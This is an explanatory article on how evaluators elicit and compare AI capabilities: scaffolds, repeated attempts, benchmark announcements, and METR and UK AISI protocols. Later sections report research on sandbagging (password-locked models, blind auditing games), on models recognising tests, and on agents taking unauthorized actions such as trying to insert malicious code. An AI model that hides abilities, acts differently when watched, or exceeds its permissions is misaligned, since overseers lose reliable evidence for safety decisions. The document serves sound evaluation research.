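Sometimes they had to estimate *C*′ from a trend. In one experiment, researchers trained the model that chose between maths solutions on human judgements of every step, instead of only on whether the final answer was right, and the score rose by 8 points. Elsewhere in the same study, about 200 times as much pretraining had raised the score by 20 points, from 52% to 72%. If scores rise evenly with the logarithm of computation, an 8-point gain is equivalent to 200^(8/20), or about 8, times as much pretraining.

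Most of the techniques they reviewed had a compute-equivalent gain above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning, where a technique needed it, typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Using the improved system could be much more expensive:

| Technique | Test | Compute-equivalent gain | Computation per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator, search and other tools (Toolformer) | Maths, factual knowledge and dates | Over 20 | Unchanged |
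| Chain-of-thought prompting | School maths | About 9 | Up to 10 times as much |
| An agent scaffold called LATS | HumanEval | Over 10 | About 80 times as much |
| Choosing from 100 solutions | School maths | Over 26 | About 200 times as much |

These figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues took them from other people's experiments. The largest PaLM model had too little training for its size. A better-trained one would have scored higher without chain-of-thought prompts, so the figure of 9 is probably too high. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from these prompts in a later set of models.

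The measure also becomes unreliable when extra training barely improves a score. Davidson and colleagues' formula gives a 1.2-million-fold gain for Minerva on a hard maths test when it submits the most common of many answers, and they consider some of these estimates implausibly high. Evaluators also can't multiply the gains from different techniques to find their combined effect. A 20-fold gain from a calculator and a 9-fold gain from chain-of-thought prompting probably won't produce a 180-fold gain together, because both techniques may fix the same arithmetic mistakes.

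Even so, the results show that a cheap change to the test can improve a model's performance as much as a far larger training run. A regulator who monitors only large training runs could therefore miss a model that becomes dangerous after someone connects it to better tools.

### Whether the gap has shrunk

Most of these examples involve models from before 2024, and developers now do more of the elicitation themselves. A commenter on *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* argues that the gap has probably shrunk or stayed about the same since GPT-4. The commenter reasons that reinforcement learning already brings out most of the easily accessible ability on the kinds of tasks developers train on, at least with the same amount of computation per task.

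The comment accepts that elicitation may be weaker on messier tasks, whose results are hard to check. It suggests estimating the gap by assuming that, with better elicitation, a model could do these tasks as well as the ones it trained on. This gives evaluators a useful rough limit, but it rests on an argument about training, not a measurement of the gap. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) also provides evidence that large gaps persist, finding that changing the scaffold shifted Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by up to 28 percentage points.

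### What the lag in published research shows

Academic research can make AI look weaker than it is, because many papers test old or cheap models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used an AI model to identify 18,574 papers that evaluated language models on applied tasks in fields such as medicine, law and education. It scored the language models on Epoch AI's capability index, which sets GPT-5 at 150. A paper's lag is the difference in score between the best model publicly available at the time of the test and the best model in the paper.

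The median lag was 10.45 points among the 12,668 papers for which the researchers could calculate it. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 is 7.9 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The lag was growing by about 4 points a year. Starace cites a median of 10.85 points and 4,766 papers for the audit, but in the September 2026 version, 4,766 is only the number of papers whose full text the researchers could analyse.

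The size of the lag depends heavily on when the tests took place, and only 18% of the papers with usable full text gave a date. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming 365 days instead lowers the median lag to 3.83 points, and assuming no delay raises it to 14.84. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and could be scored, the median lag was 3.52 points. Those papers may not be typical, but their result is a good reason not to rely on the headline figure. The evidence that papers lag behind the frontier is much stronger than the evidence that they lag by 10 points.

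Gringras and Salahshoor call this lag a "publication elicitation gap", but it compares two different models rather than measuring how much more better elicitation could get out of the same one. The lag is zero for a paper that tests the best model available, even with a terrible prompt, and can be large for one that elicits an older model perfectly.

Many papers omit details about elicitation. Of 524 papers on models with a reasoning mode, only 21% disclosed whether it was on. Among papers on models that could use tools, only 5.6% disclosed whether the models had access to them during testing. Readers of the other papers can't tell whether the researchers tested the model under good conditions.

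The lag also doesn't show that a paper's conclusion is wrong, because Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the tests with newer models. If outdated models were the main reason for negative findings, papers with negative conclusions should have larger lags than those with positive ones, but the audit found no significant difference.

Many papers generalise too far. The researchers estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI or language models as a class. Someone who reads that "AI fails at clinical diagnosis" should find out which model was tested, when, and with what settings. The result may be accurate for that model but out of date as a description of AI.

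### Claims of very large underestimation

Some estimates of hidden ability are large because they combine several models. Suppose that on a ten-question test, model A gets only questions 1 to 8 right and model B gets only questions 3 to 10 right. Someone who always knew which model to ask would score 100%, but neither model can do better than 80% alone.

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, did a similar calculation with 21 models and 16 benchmarks. Choosing among many models and many attempts gave 82% fewer errors than using the best single model on each benchmark. The statement in the paper's full title that benchmarks "miss 82% of model performance" refers to this reduction in errors. It does not mean that a typical model can do several times as much as its scores show.

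Fowler and colleagues first calculated the score of a perfect selector, which always picks the model most likely to answer each question correctly. This reduced errors by 54% on average, after correcting for the chance that the model with the best results in only ten attempts per question was just lucky. But the 54% is an average of percentage reductions, so it gives great weight to tests on which the best model already made few errors. A rise from 97.4% to 99.5% on one programming test counts as an 80% reduction in errors, while a rise from 40.8% to 49.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 counts as only 14%. Average accuracy across the benchmarks rose from 82.4% to 88.8%.

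The 82% result came from giving each of the 21 models ten attempts at every question and assuming a judge that never makes a mistake, so a question counted as correct if any of the 210 answers was right. Average accuracy rose to 95.2%, but the average cost per question was about 55 times that of the best single model, even with the judge assumed to be free.

A perfect judge also makes multiple-choice tests almost meaningless. If 21 models each guess at random on a question with four options, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.75²¹, or 99.8%. The 100% score reported on GPQA-Diamond with this method is therefore hardly evidence of scientific ability.

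Fowler and colleagues acknowledge that real judges make errors and cost money. Their results are useful to people who want to combine models, but they don't measure how much hidden ability any one model has. To measure that, an evaluator would have to keep the model fixed and choose among its attempts with a method that users have, such as running software tests.

Gringras and Salahshoor's most dramatic example combines weaker elicitation with weaker models, so it can't show how much of the drop comes from each. Only as an illustration, they calculate that nine changes, including weaker tools and less reasoning, could reduce a score on SWE-bench Verified from 80.8% to 9.9%. The first score belongs to Claude Opus 4.6, but the three steps based on direct measurements also switch to older models, ending with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Those three steps alone bring the score down to about 34%. The researchers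 estimated the other six effects from the closest public comparisons and multiplied all nine together as if they were independent.

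## Comparing scores taken under different conditions

Better elicitation gives a more accurate score, but one that can't be compared with the old scores. The change in score can be large. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, puts a model into an unfamiliar two-dimensional game without instructions and scores it by how efficiently it plays compared with people. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes running GPT-5.6 Sol in a scaffold that kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Anyone who saw only the old and new scores could think that OpenAI had built a better model.

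A higher score may mean that the model has changed or that people can now do more with the same model. A new scaffold lets people do something they couldn't do before, but it doesn't change the model. If the rise came from settings that users could have switched on all along, the ability was already there and the earlier score understated it. A regulator assessing what a released model makes possible needs to know whether people can do more with it, while a forecaster tracking progress in training needs to know whether the model itself has changed.

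### How far a scaffold can move a score

Starace set out to measure this effect on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants that require web searches, file reading and several steps of work. Starace registered the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting data, then gave 139 questions to five models, with three attempts at each question in each of three scaffolds:

- ReAct, a loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting.
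- Planner-actor-rater, in which the model plans, acts and then checks its own work in three separate roles.
- Planner-executor, in which the model writes a complete plan and then carries it out in a fresh conversation.

On the 86 harder questions, the scores were:

| Model | ReAct | Planner-actor-rater | Planner-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% |
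| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

A different model leads in each column. If one evaluator tested Opus with planner-actor-rater and another tested Gemini with ReAct, Opus would appear to be 14 points ahead. If they instead tested Opus with ReAct and Gemini with planner-executor, Opus would appear to be 30 points behind.

Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Among the Claude models, this held on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28, so Opus, the strongest Claude model, was the most sensitive to the scaffold. GPT-5.5's scores varied by only about 6 points. An evaluator therefore can't assume a new model is too capable for the scaffold to matter.

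The exact sizes are less certain. Only 5,907 of the 6,255 planned runs finished. The unfinished runs all involved Claude models, and most failed to finish because Anthropic's interface returned an error code that the client software couldn't read. The table leaves out the attempts with that error, which assumes the model would have done as well on them as on the rest. Counting them as failures cuts Opus's gap from 28 points to 14 and puts GPT-5.5 ahead in two of the three columns.

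The scaffolds also had different tools. ReAct had an interactive browser instead of a search tool, and no text editor. The other two had identical tools, and Opus's scores in those two differ by only 1 point, so the tools may explain much of Opus's 28-point gap. Haiku's scores in the same two scaffolds differ by 26 points, so the scaffold's structure can matter too. Starace kept reasoning mode off for every model to control costs, although the registered plan was to use it. Models that reason before acting might get less benefit from a separate planning step.

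Public leaderboards show similar ranges without the controls. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) examined 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared with nine scaffolds and solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 problems, a range of 29.8 percentage points. The top thirty submissions, which used various models, were within 8.8 points of one another. Differences between scaffolds don't account for all of the Sonnet range, since one team submitted Sonnet three times under the same scaffold name and solved 198, 277 and 314 problems.

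The Center for AI Safety found that running two models in the same scaffold can reverse a comparison. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.4 led Claude Opus 4.6 by 57.7% to 53.4% in the developers' own figures. When the Center ran both in a scaffold that offers only a command line, Opus led by 56.7% to 50.5%. In OpenAI's Codex scaffold, GPT-5.4 rose to 54.7%, and two smaller versions gained 12 and 15 points. A shared scaffold makes the conditions equal, but one model may still be better suited to it.

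On a small test, random variation between runs can look like an effect of the scaffold. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tried several scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks, and the same model's score moved by up to 27 points. But rerunning Claude Sonnet 4.6 in an identical set-up also changed its score, from 73% to 87%.

### Whether rankings survive a change of scaffold

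Even if scores depend so much on the scaffold, the order of the models might still be trustworthy. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) provides some support for this. The study used a subset of tasks to predict each agent's full result across eight benchmarks. For agents built on a scaffold new to the method, the best predictions put about 90% of pairs in the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but explained only 65% of the variation in the actual scores. On Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing test, the score predictions were worse than guessing the average, but the order was still mostly right.

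This is useful to anyone who wants a cheaper leaderboard, but it doesn't show that models keep their order when the scaffold changes. An agent here is a model paired with a scaffold, and its subset score and full score both come from the same pair. Seven of the eight benchmarks also had only two scaffolds.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measures how closely rankings of the same models on the same tasks agree across scaffolds, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The estimates ranged from 0.15 on Online Mind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. They are rough, with a 95% interval for Online Mind2Web from almost 0 to 0.58. Yet Ndzomga could predict the order of agents on Online Mind2Web well, so the ranking of agents on a benchmark can be stable even when the ranking of models changes with the scaffold.

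Adding tasks doesn't solve this. Even with infinitely many tasks, the reliability of a model ranking can't exceed

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \sigma_{MA}^2/n_a}$$

where $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance between models that persists across scaffolds, $\sigma_{MA}^2$ is the variance that arises because some models suit some scaffolds better, and $n_a$ is the number of scaffolds. If the two variances are equal, the limit is 0.5 with one scaffold and 0.75 with three. In Hardy and colleagues' data, unlimited tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.10. A monitor who wants to claim that one model is better than another, whatever the scaffold, should spend the budget on a second and third scaffold before adding tasks.

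### What repeated attempts do to a score

Extra attempts can produce a larger apparent jump than a new scaffold. With a success rate of *p* on each independent attempt, pass@k (the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts) is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

If a model has a 5% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is 40% with 10 attempts and 92% with 50. If a developer reports the old model's score from one attempt and the new model's from 50, the reported score will rise from 5% to 92% even if the models are equally good.

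A model with a 5% chance of solving each task per attempt would solve about 92% of the tasks if given 50 attempts at each. If it instead has a 10% chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the others, its average is still 5%, but 50 attempts raise its score only to about 50%. If it always solves one task in twenty and never solves the rest, extra attempts don't raise its score at all. An evaluator therefore needs the results for each task to convert a score from one number of attempts to another.

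The 92% is also only the chance that at least one of the 50 answers is correct. Someone who can run software tests or a proof checker may find a correct answer, but someone who picks at random is still right 5% of the time. An imperfect checker gives a result in between. If it accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones, each attempt has a 5% chance of producing a correct answer that passes and a 4.75% chance of producing a wrong one that passes. A user who takes the first accepted answer will then be right about half the time. The 92% therefore counts as a capability only for tasks on which realistic users can recognise a correct answer.

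### Cases from public announcements

The best-known example is OpenAI's o3, a model that the company demonstrated in December 2024 and released the following April:

| Benchmark | December demonstration | Released model |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Over 25% | About 10% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 75.7% or 87.5%, depending on computation | 41% at low effort, 53% at medium |

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, most of them unpublished. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*, OpenAI said that o3 scored over 25% when using a large amount of computation, at a time when no other model had scored above about 2%. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, then tested the released model and got about 10%. OpenAI's figure was probably an upper bound from a version that used more computation. Candid.Technology reports that OpenAI had also optimised the released model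 for cost and everyday use, and that Epoch AI had updated the problem set. The released model still scored about five times the earlier best, so o3 was a real advance, but users got a smaller gain than OpenAI's figure suggested.

ARC-AGI-1 consists of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the demonstration version of o3 scored 75.7% with 6 samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. Taking 1,024 samples used 172 times as much computation and raised the estimated cost per puzzle from $26 to $4,560, compared with the about $5 ARC Prize could pay a person to solve one.

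ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) explains why the released model's scores aren't comparable with the demonstration version's. The released version was a different model and had less computation available. OpenAI had also trained the demonstration version on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles, but had not trained the released one on them directly. With three differences, nobody can tell from these scores how much each contributed.

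Scores can also mislead when a model doesn't answer every question. At its high-effort setting, the released model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right, which looks close to the demonstration result. But the answers that came back first were more often correct, so the 37 were probably easier than the rest. The score on all 100 would be 30% if the other 63 counted as failures and 93% if they counted as successes. ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard.

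In 2025 Meta publicized the results of a special version of its Llama 4 model on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Developers could download only a different version. Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that Meta denied artificially boosting its scores, but that its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later admitted the company had "fudged" the results. A result from an unreleased version can be evidence of what a company can build, but not of what the public can do with the released version.

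The comparison model's score can also change. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its announcement listed the model at 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier. According to Forlini, the figure for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 changed from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83% within about a day. Astra's score stayed the same, but its lead went from about 10 points to 20 and then to 15. The percentages are consistent with the 41 private problems that Epoch AI lists for that tier, and in that case the first revision was a difference of four problems. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the checkpoint, scaffold and run.

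Epoch AI had a similar problem with its own SWE-bench Verified results in February 2026, when it upgraded the scaffold, the test environments and the token limits, and scores rose significantly. If it had used the new set-up only for new models, its chart would have shown an apparent jump in AI progress that month. Instead, it reran key models, gave the upgraded benchmark a new version number and removed the older results from its default graph. That graph now covers a shorter period, because models that were not rerun no longer appear on it.

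### Conditions to match and the crossed design

Before comparing two scores, a monitor should match these conditions or report how they differ:

- The exact model version, its reasoning effort, whether the public can use it, and any training on the benchmark's practice material.
- The scaffold's version, prompts, tools and network access. Prompts can leak answers: *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* cites a finding that an official scaffold for the benchmark τ-bench loads examples that overlap with the test.
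- The limits on tokens and time, and the cost per task. Epoch AI, for example, states its limit of 2 million tokens per task, not counting text that the model rereads from a cache.
- The number of attempts and the method of choosing the final answer.
- The benchmark version, any tasks left out, and the grader.
- The number of runs that never finished and how the evaluator scored them.

When a new model and a new scaffold arrive together, the way to separate their effects is to test both models in both scaffolds. This is a crossed design. The published results on ARC-AGI-3 come close to supplying all four scores:

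| Model | Standard scaffold | Scaffold that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (old) | 7.8% | About 23% |
| GPT-6 Astra (new) | 62.7% | 99.9% |

Astra's scores are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The earlier model's 7.8% is from Januschewsky's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The table shows this score multiplied by three to allow for the two settings, on the assumption that the score came from the standard scaffold.

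If the old model's 7.8% was measured with the standard scaffold, the 92-point rise to 99.9% comes from both the new model and the better scaffold. The new model adds 55 points with the standard scaffold and 77 with the better one. The better scaffold adds about 16 points for the old model and 37 for the new one. Because the new model benefits more from the better scaffold, there is no single correct way to divide the 92 points, and a monitor should report both ranges. If the 7.8% already included the better settings, the old model would score 2.6% with the standard scaffold and 7.8% with the better one, and the new model would add 60 to 92 points. On either assumption, Astra is much better than its predecessor, and the scaffold also made a large difference.

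This comparison doesn't cleanly separate the effects of model and scaffold. EconoTimes (2026) reports that Astra ran at maximum reasoning effort in the standard scaffold but at high effort in the other. OpenAI's scaffold for Sol may also have differed from the one ARC Prize used for Astra. A proper test would run all four combinations of model and scaffold on the same tasks and hold all other conditions constant.

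The comparison also needs enough tasks. With 500 tasks and scores near 70%, the difference between two scores has a margin of error of nearly 6 points, and the estimate of how much more the scaffold helps one model than the other has a margin of 8 points. Comparing results task by task usually narrows both margins. If the developer built the new scaffold around the new model, the old model may do badly in it for that reason alone, so it is worth also testing both models in a third scaffold that favours neither.

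If the developer has withdrawn the old model, the monitor can still run the new one in the old scaffold. Comparing that result with the old model's published score shows whether the new model does better under the old conditions, provided the tasks, number of attempts and grader are also the same.

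## Eliciting until a low score can be trusted

Matching test conditions makes two scores comparable, but both can still be too low. This matters most when a developer cites a low score as evidence that a model can't do something dangerous. In March 2024 METR published guidelines for testing such claims, and UK AISI later developed a protocol for its own teams.

METR wants to estimate what a model could do after moderate further work, without making the evaluator do all of that work. A thief could fine-tune a stolen model, and the users of a public one will try far more prompts than any evaluator can. Active elicitation also makes it harder for a developer to pass by tuning a model to fail the test's particular tasks. METR hopes that a small, experienced team can follow its guidelines within a month. It had not yet run a full evaluation this way when it published them, and it describes its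 recommendations as informed guesses.

### Preparing the test

An evaluator needs separate tasks for practice and for the final score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, citing UK AISI's protocol, recommends three sets: two to five items for first experiments, 70% to 80% of the items for tuning prompts and settings, and 20% to 30% for the final score. Nobody should look at the final items until tuning is over.

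The Network offers these percentages only as a starting point, and they can leave too few final items to support a claim of inability. For example, 25% of a 200-item benchmark is 50 items, and a model that fails all 50 could still have a true success rate of up to about 6%. An evaluator with a large benchmark should move items from the tuning set to the final set. Variants of the same task should stay in the same set, because otherwise the evaluator is in effect tuning on the final items.

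UK AISI's researchers also establish a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a pilot study. They report the techniques that failed as well as those that worked, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. Outsiders can use this record to judge how hard the evaluators tried.

The model then needs a strong set-up. METR's minimum includes basic fine-tuning to follow instructions and use tools, room to reason, a command line, and a way to manage tasks too long for the model to process at once. If there are several versions of the model or scaffold, the evaluator should use the one that performs best. If a new model handles tools noticeably worse than its predecessor, the set-up probably needs more work.

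UK AISI also considers who might misuse the model, because people differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing resources. A system in which several copies of a model criticise one another may be too difficult for a lone amateur but easy for a well-funded group. The same model can therefore have two well-elicited scores, one for each kind of user.

### Sorting the failures

The UK AI Security Institute points out that a pass rate shows how often an agent fails, but not why. METR's method depends on finding out why. It divides failures into three kinds and treats each differently:

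| Kind of failure | Example | On development tasks | On final tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixable (METR calls these "spurious") | The model refuses, or the scaffold cuts off the instructions | Fix every one | Fix and rerun, correct the error and continue, or count as a success |
| Trade-off | The model checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Look for a fix that doesn't harm other tasks | Leave, unless the evaluator decided earlier to correct it |
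| Real | The model misunderstands a hard technical concept | Try to improve the model or scaffold | Leave |

An attentive person with no expertise in the subject should be able to spot and correct a fixable failure. Fixable failures also tend to recur in the same direction. If a model always underestimates how hard tasks are, a line in the prompt may correct this. If it underestimates the difficulty of some tasks and overestimates that of others, it has poor judgement, which METR counts as a real failure.

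Suppose a developer will add safeguards if a model can complete 40% of a set of security exercises. After development, the model completes 10 of the 50 final exercises. The evaluators read the 40 failed attempts and judge 12 failures fixable, 10 trade-offs and 18 real. The score now depends on what they do next:

| Treatment | Successes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave every failure | 10 | 20% |
| Fix and rerun the 12 fixable failures, of which 5 now succeed | 15 | 30% |
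| Count all 12 fixable failures as successes | 22 | 44% |
| The same, after a reviewer reclassifies 4 of the 12 as real | 18 | 36% |
| Count the original 12 and the 10 trade-offs as successes | 32 | 64% |

Counting fixable failures as successes is quick, but it assumes that the model would have solved every one of those exercises. In the fourth row, the evaluators first thought the model had submitted four answers without checking them. The reviewer found that it had checked them but missed the errors, which is a reasoning failure. That correction lowers the score from 44% to 36%, taking it below the developer's threshold.

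Rerunning gives the best estimate, 30%, but with 50 exercises the margin of error is about 13 points, so the true rate could be above 40%. The evaluators would need more than 80 exercises at the same score to rule that out.

Classification gives evaluators a lot of discretion, so METR asks them to explain every failed final run in writing. A third party can then check the explanations against the transcripts. If excluding or repeating runs lowers the total score significantly, METR treats this as evidence of gaming. It also asks evaluators to change and rerun a task after a suspicious success only if there is a clear bug or a new human attempt shows that the task has become much easier.

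### Deciding when to stop

METR's stopping rule requires the evaluator to fix every fixable failure on the development tasks. The evaluator must then either deal with all the other major types of failure, or deal with the five most important and find that new types keep appearing. The second option limits the work, but it can leave failures that another month would have fixed. If time runs out before the evaluator meets the rule, as with o1-preview, the result is only a lower bound on what the model can do.

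METR (2024) also recommends an appropriate token budget for each task and an appropriate number of runs. The budget is high enough only if the score has stopped rising. If a model solves 10% of tasks with 1 million tokens, 16% with 2 million and 22% with 4 million, the evaluator has not found where the score levels off. If the scores were 10%, 11% and 11%, a larger budget would probably add little, at least in that scaffold.

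The number of runs can vary by task. Pilditch, in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes optstop, a program that keeps testing where results are uncertain and stops when the range of plausible success rates is narrow enough or has stopped changing. The UK AI Security Institute's *Optimal stopping* reports that optstop cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97% in trials on public benchmarks.

Stopping early is riskiest when successes are rare, because a short run may contain none. Optstop therefore requires more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%. This reduces error from chance, but not error from a confusing prompt.

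### How elicitation can overshoot

Too much tuning can make a model look more capable than it is. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 50 tasks, and the model's true success rate is 30% with every prompt. If the results vary independently, the best of the 20 scores will average about 42%. The evaluator might conclude that the best prompt revealed an ability, but the model would still average 30% with that prompt on new tasks.

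This is why the final tasks must stay unseen. METR treats a much higher score on the development tasks than on the final ones as a sign of possible overfitting. It suggests also testing a less-tuned agent, because a scaffold built too closely around the development tasks can do worse on new ones. Overfitting can therefore lead evaluators to underestimate a model's capability as well as overestimate it.

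Evaluators can also give away part of the answer. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) defines a model as having a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, and a prompt as unreasonable if it effectively supplies the capability. In a test of whether a model can translate French words, for example, it's fair to ask the model to imitate a professional translator but not to give it a French–English dictionary.

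METR makes a similar distinction between general and task-specific information. Evaluators may tell an agent the date or explain how its tools work, because that helps on every task. But if they name the function that contains a bug, they do some of the debugging for the agent.

Testing on held-out tasks exposes tricks that work only on the development tasks. It doesn't expose hints that an evaluator gives during the final runs, so the evaluator should write the final instructions in advance. It also doesn't show whether fine-tuning elicited an ability the model already had or taught it a new one, because fine-tuning that teaches a general skill raises scores on unseen tasks too. The higher score is still the relevant one if the people the evaluator is worried about can fine-tune the model, but it may overstate what they can do if they can only send it prompts.

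### Refusals and models without them

METR counts ethical refusals as fixable because a little fine-tuning usually removes them. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 50 tasks and solves 10 of the other 20. Its score of 20% describes what an ordinary user gets. Its 50% success rate on the tasks it attempted is a better guide to its ability, but that rate could be too high or too low, depending on whether it refused the hardest tasks or the easiest.

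Testing a version without refusals avoids this guesswork. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol along with the final one. UK AISI has also run security tests with unrestricted internet access and cyber safeguards disabled, to measure the most that models can do. These conditions carry their own risks. eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions* reports that the 19 actions occurred in 10 of 122 runs, and that in the most serious case an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. Evaluators who remove a model's safeguards therefore need to contain it more strictly.

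The International Network asks evaluators to state whether safeguards were on and to describe any attempts to bypass them. Refusals are easy to see, but sandbagging, a model's deliberate underperformance on a test, can look like a real lack of ability.

### Models trained to hide an ability

To test whether elicitation would overcome sandbagging, researchers need a model with a hidden ability that they can verify. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to do well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the ability without the password.

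| Method | What it recovered |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on good demonstrations | Most of the hidden performance in programming and maths, often from one example; MMLU took a few hundred; explaining errors in code never fully recovered |
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations from a weaker model | More than the weaker model could do itself, but less than the full hidden performance |
| Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers | Most of the performance in programming and in explaining errors, but less in maths, where the model rarely succeeded at the start |

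The result for weak demonstrations is relevant to real safety tests. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities after fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. A low score after such training could reflect the earlier model's limits rather than Claude 3's.

Reinforcement learning depended on the starting point because it strengthens successful attempts, so the model must already succeed sometimes. One of the methods sampled 640 solutions in each round. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, about 94% of such rounds will contain no successes.

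Demonstrations on one subject often unlocked performance on others, which is encouraging for evaluators who have examples for only some of their tasks. This worked less well when the original training hadn't covered the new subject. The locks may also have been unusually easy to undo, since the researchers had added most of them by fine-tuning. When they trained small models with the lock from the beginning, unlocking took two to four times as many examples, though still not many. They made no special effort to make the locks resist clever prompts, so their experiments provide little evidence about how well prompting works.

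### A blind test of the methods

Unlike Greenblatt and colleagues, the testers in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) didn't know which models had hidden abilities. Researchers from UK AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic split into two teams. One team prepared two sandbagging models and three honest ones, and gave some of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. The other team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models without training any model, then 80 more with training allowed.

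After the first phase, the testers had classified only one model correctly. They suspected all three honest models, and the only model they were confident was fit for release was a sandbagger. One of the honest models was a small model with extra layers that made it look larger, so the testers expected it to do better and found its mistakes suspicious.

The methods varied greatly in usefulness:

- **Prompting** was unreliable. The testers tried worked examples and 16 other standing instructions, including Bible verses. Honest models often improved as much as the sandbaggers did.
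- **Probes**, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger across many tasks. But some harmless habits also set them off.
- **Random noise** in the parameters, which the researchers tried after the game, raised accuracy by about 9% on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 4% elsewhere. The difference was too small and inconsistent to identify sandbagging.
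- **Training against refusals** recovered no hidden performance.
- **Fine-tuning on one correct demonstration** from the same test recovered the full hidden performance of both sandbaggers, but it also raised some honest models' scores by 10 points.

Training helped the testers identify one of the sandbaggers, but they still classified only two of the five models correctly. They had no time to train on tasks that involved tools, which were the only tasks on which the other sandbagger held back. When the researchers later trained that model on a single demonstration, its score on security exercises rose by 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13. The gain from training is therefore a poor measure of how much a model was holding back.

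Overshooting was even clearer in tic-tac-toe. One demonstration brought most models close to 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and the model only had to repeat the winning moves. The testers also chose the stage of training that scored best on the evaluation itself, which favours high scores.

Detecting sandbagging is harder than eliciting hidden ability because the tester has to distinguish ability the model is hiding from ability that weak elicitation missed. An evaluator who only needs an upper bound can skip detection and train every model on the tasks of concern, as Taylor and colleagues recommend for now. Training on other tasks isn't a safe substitute, since it recovered almost none of the lost performance in the model that underperformed on one kind of task. Both sandbagging models came from a single Llama model, and naturally occurring sandbagging might be harder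 to remove.

Clinical psychologists have a simpler test for faked memory problems. On multiple-choice questions, someone who doesn't know the answers should score about as well as someone guessing, so a much lower score suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. With 100 four-option questions, guessing gives about 25 right answers, and 10 or fewer would happen by chance less than once in 1,000 tests. But *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) found that small models told to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answers. A model that always picks the first option scores about 25% if the right answers are evenly spread, so a score near chance doesn't rule out sandbagging.

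### Whether models recognise tests

To underperform strategically on tests, a model must be able to distinguish them from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) had 12 models classify 746 transcripts as tests or real use. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, where guessing gives 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest closed model in each developer's family did best.

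These figures measure what models can recognise when asked, not how often they consider the question during a task. Even this measurement needs elicitation tailored to each model, because questions that worked well for one model did worse for others, and using the same set for all understated awareness by up to 0.08.

Evaluators can also count how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it is being tested, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, found such remarks in 16% of GPT-5.6 Sol's samples from alignment tests, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Transformer noted that OpenAI warned in its system card against taking the lower rate as reassurance.

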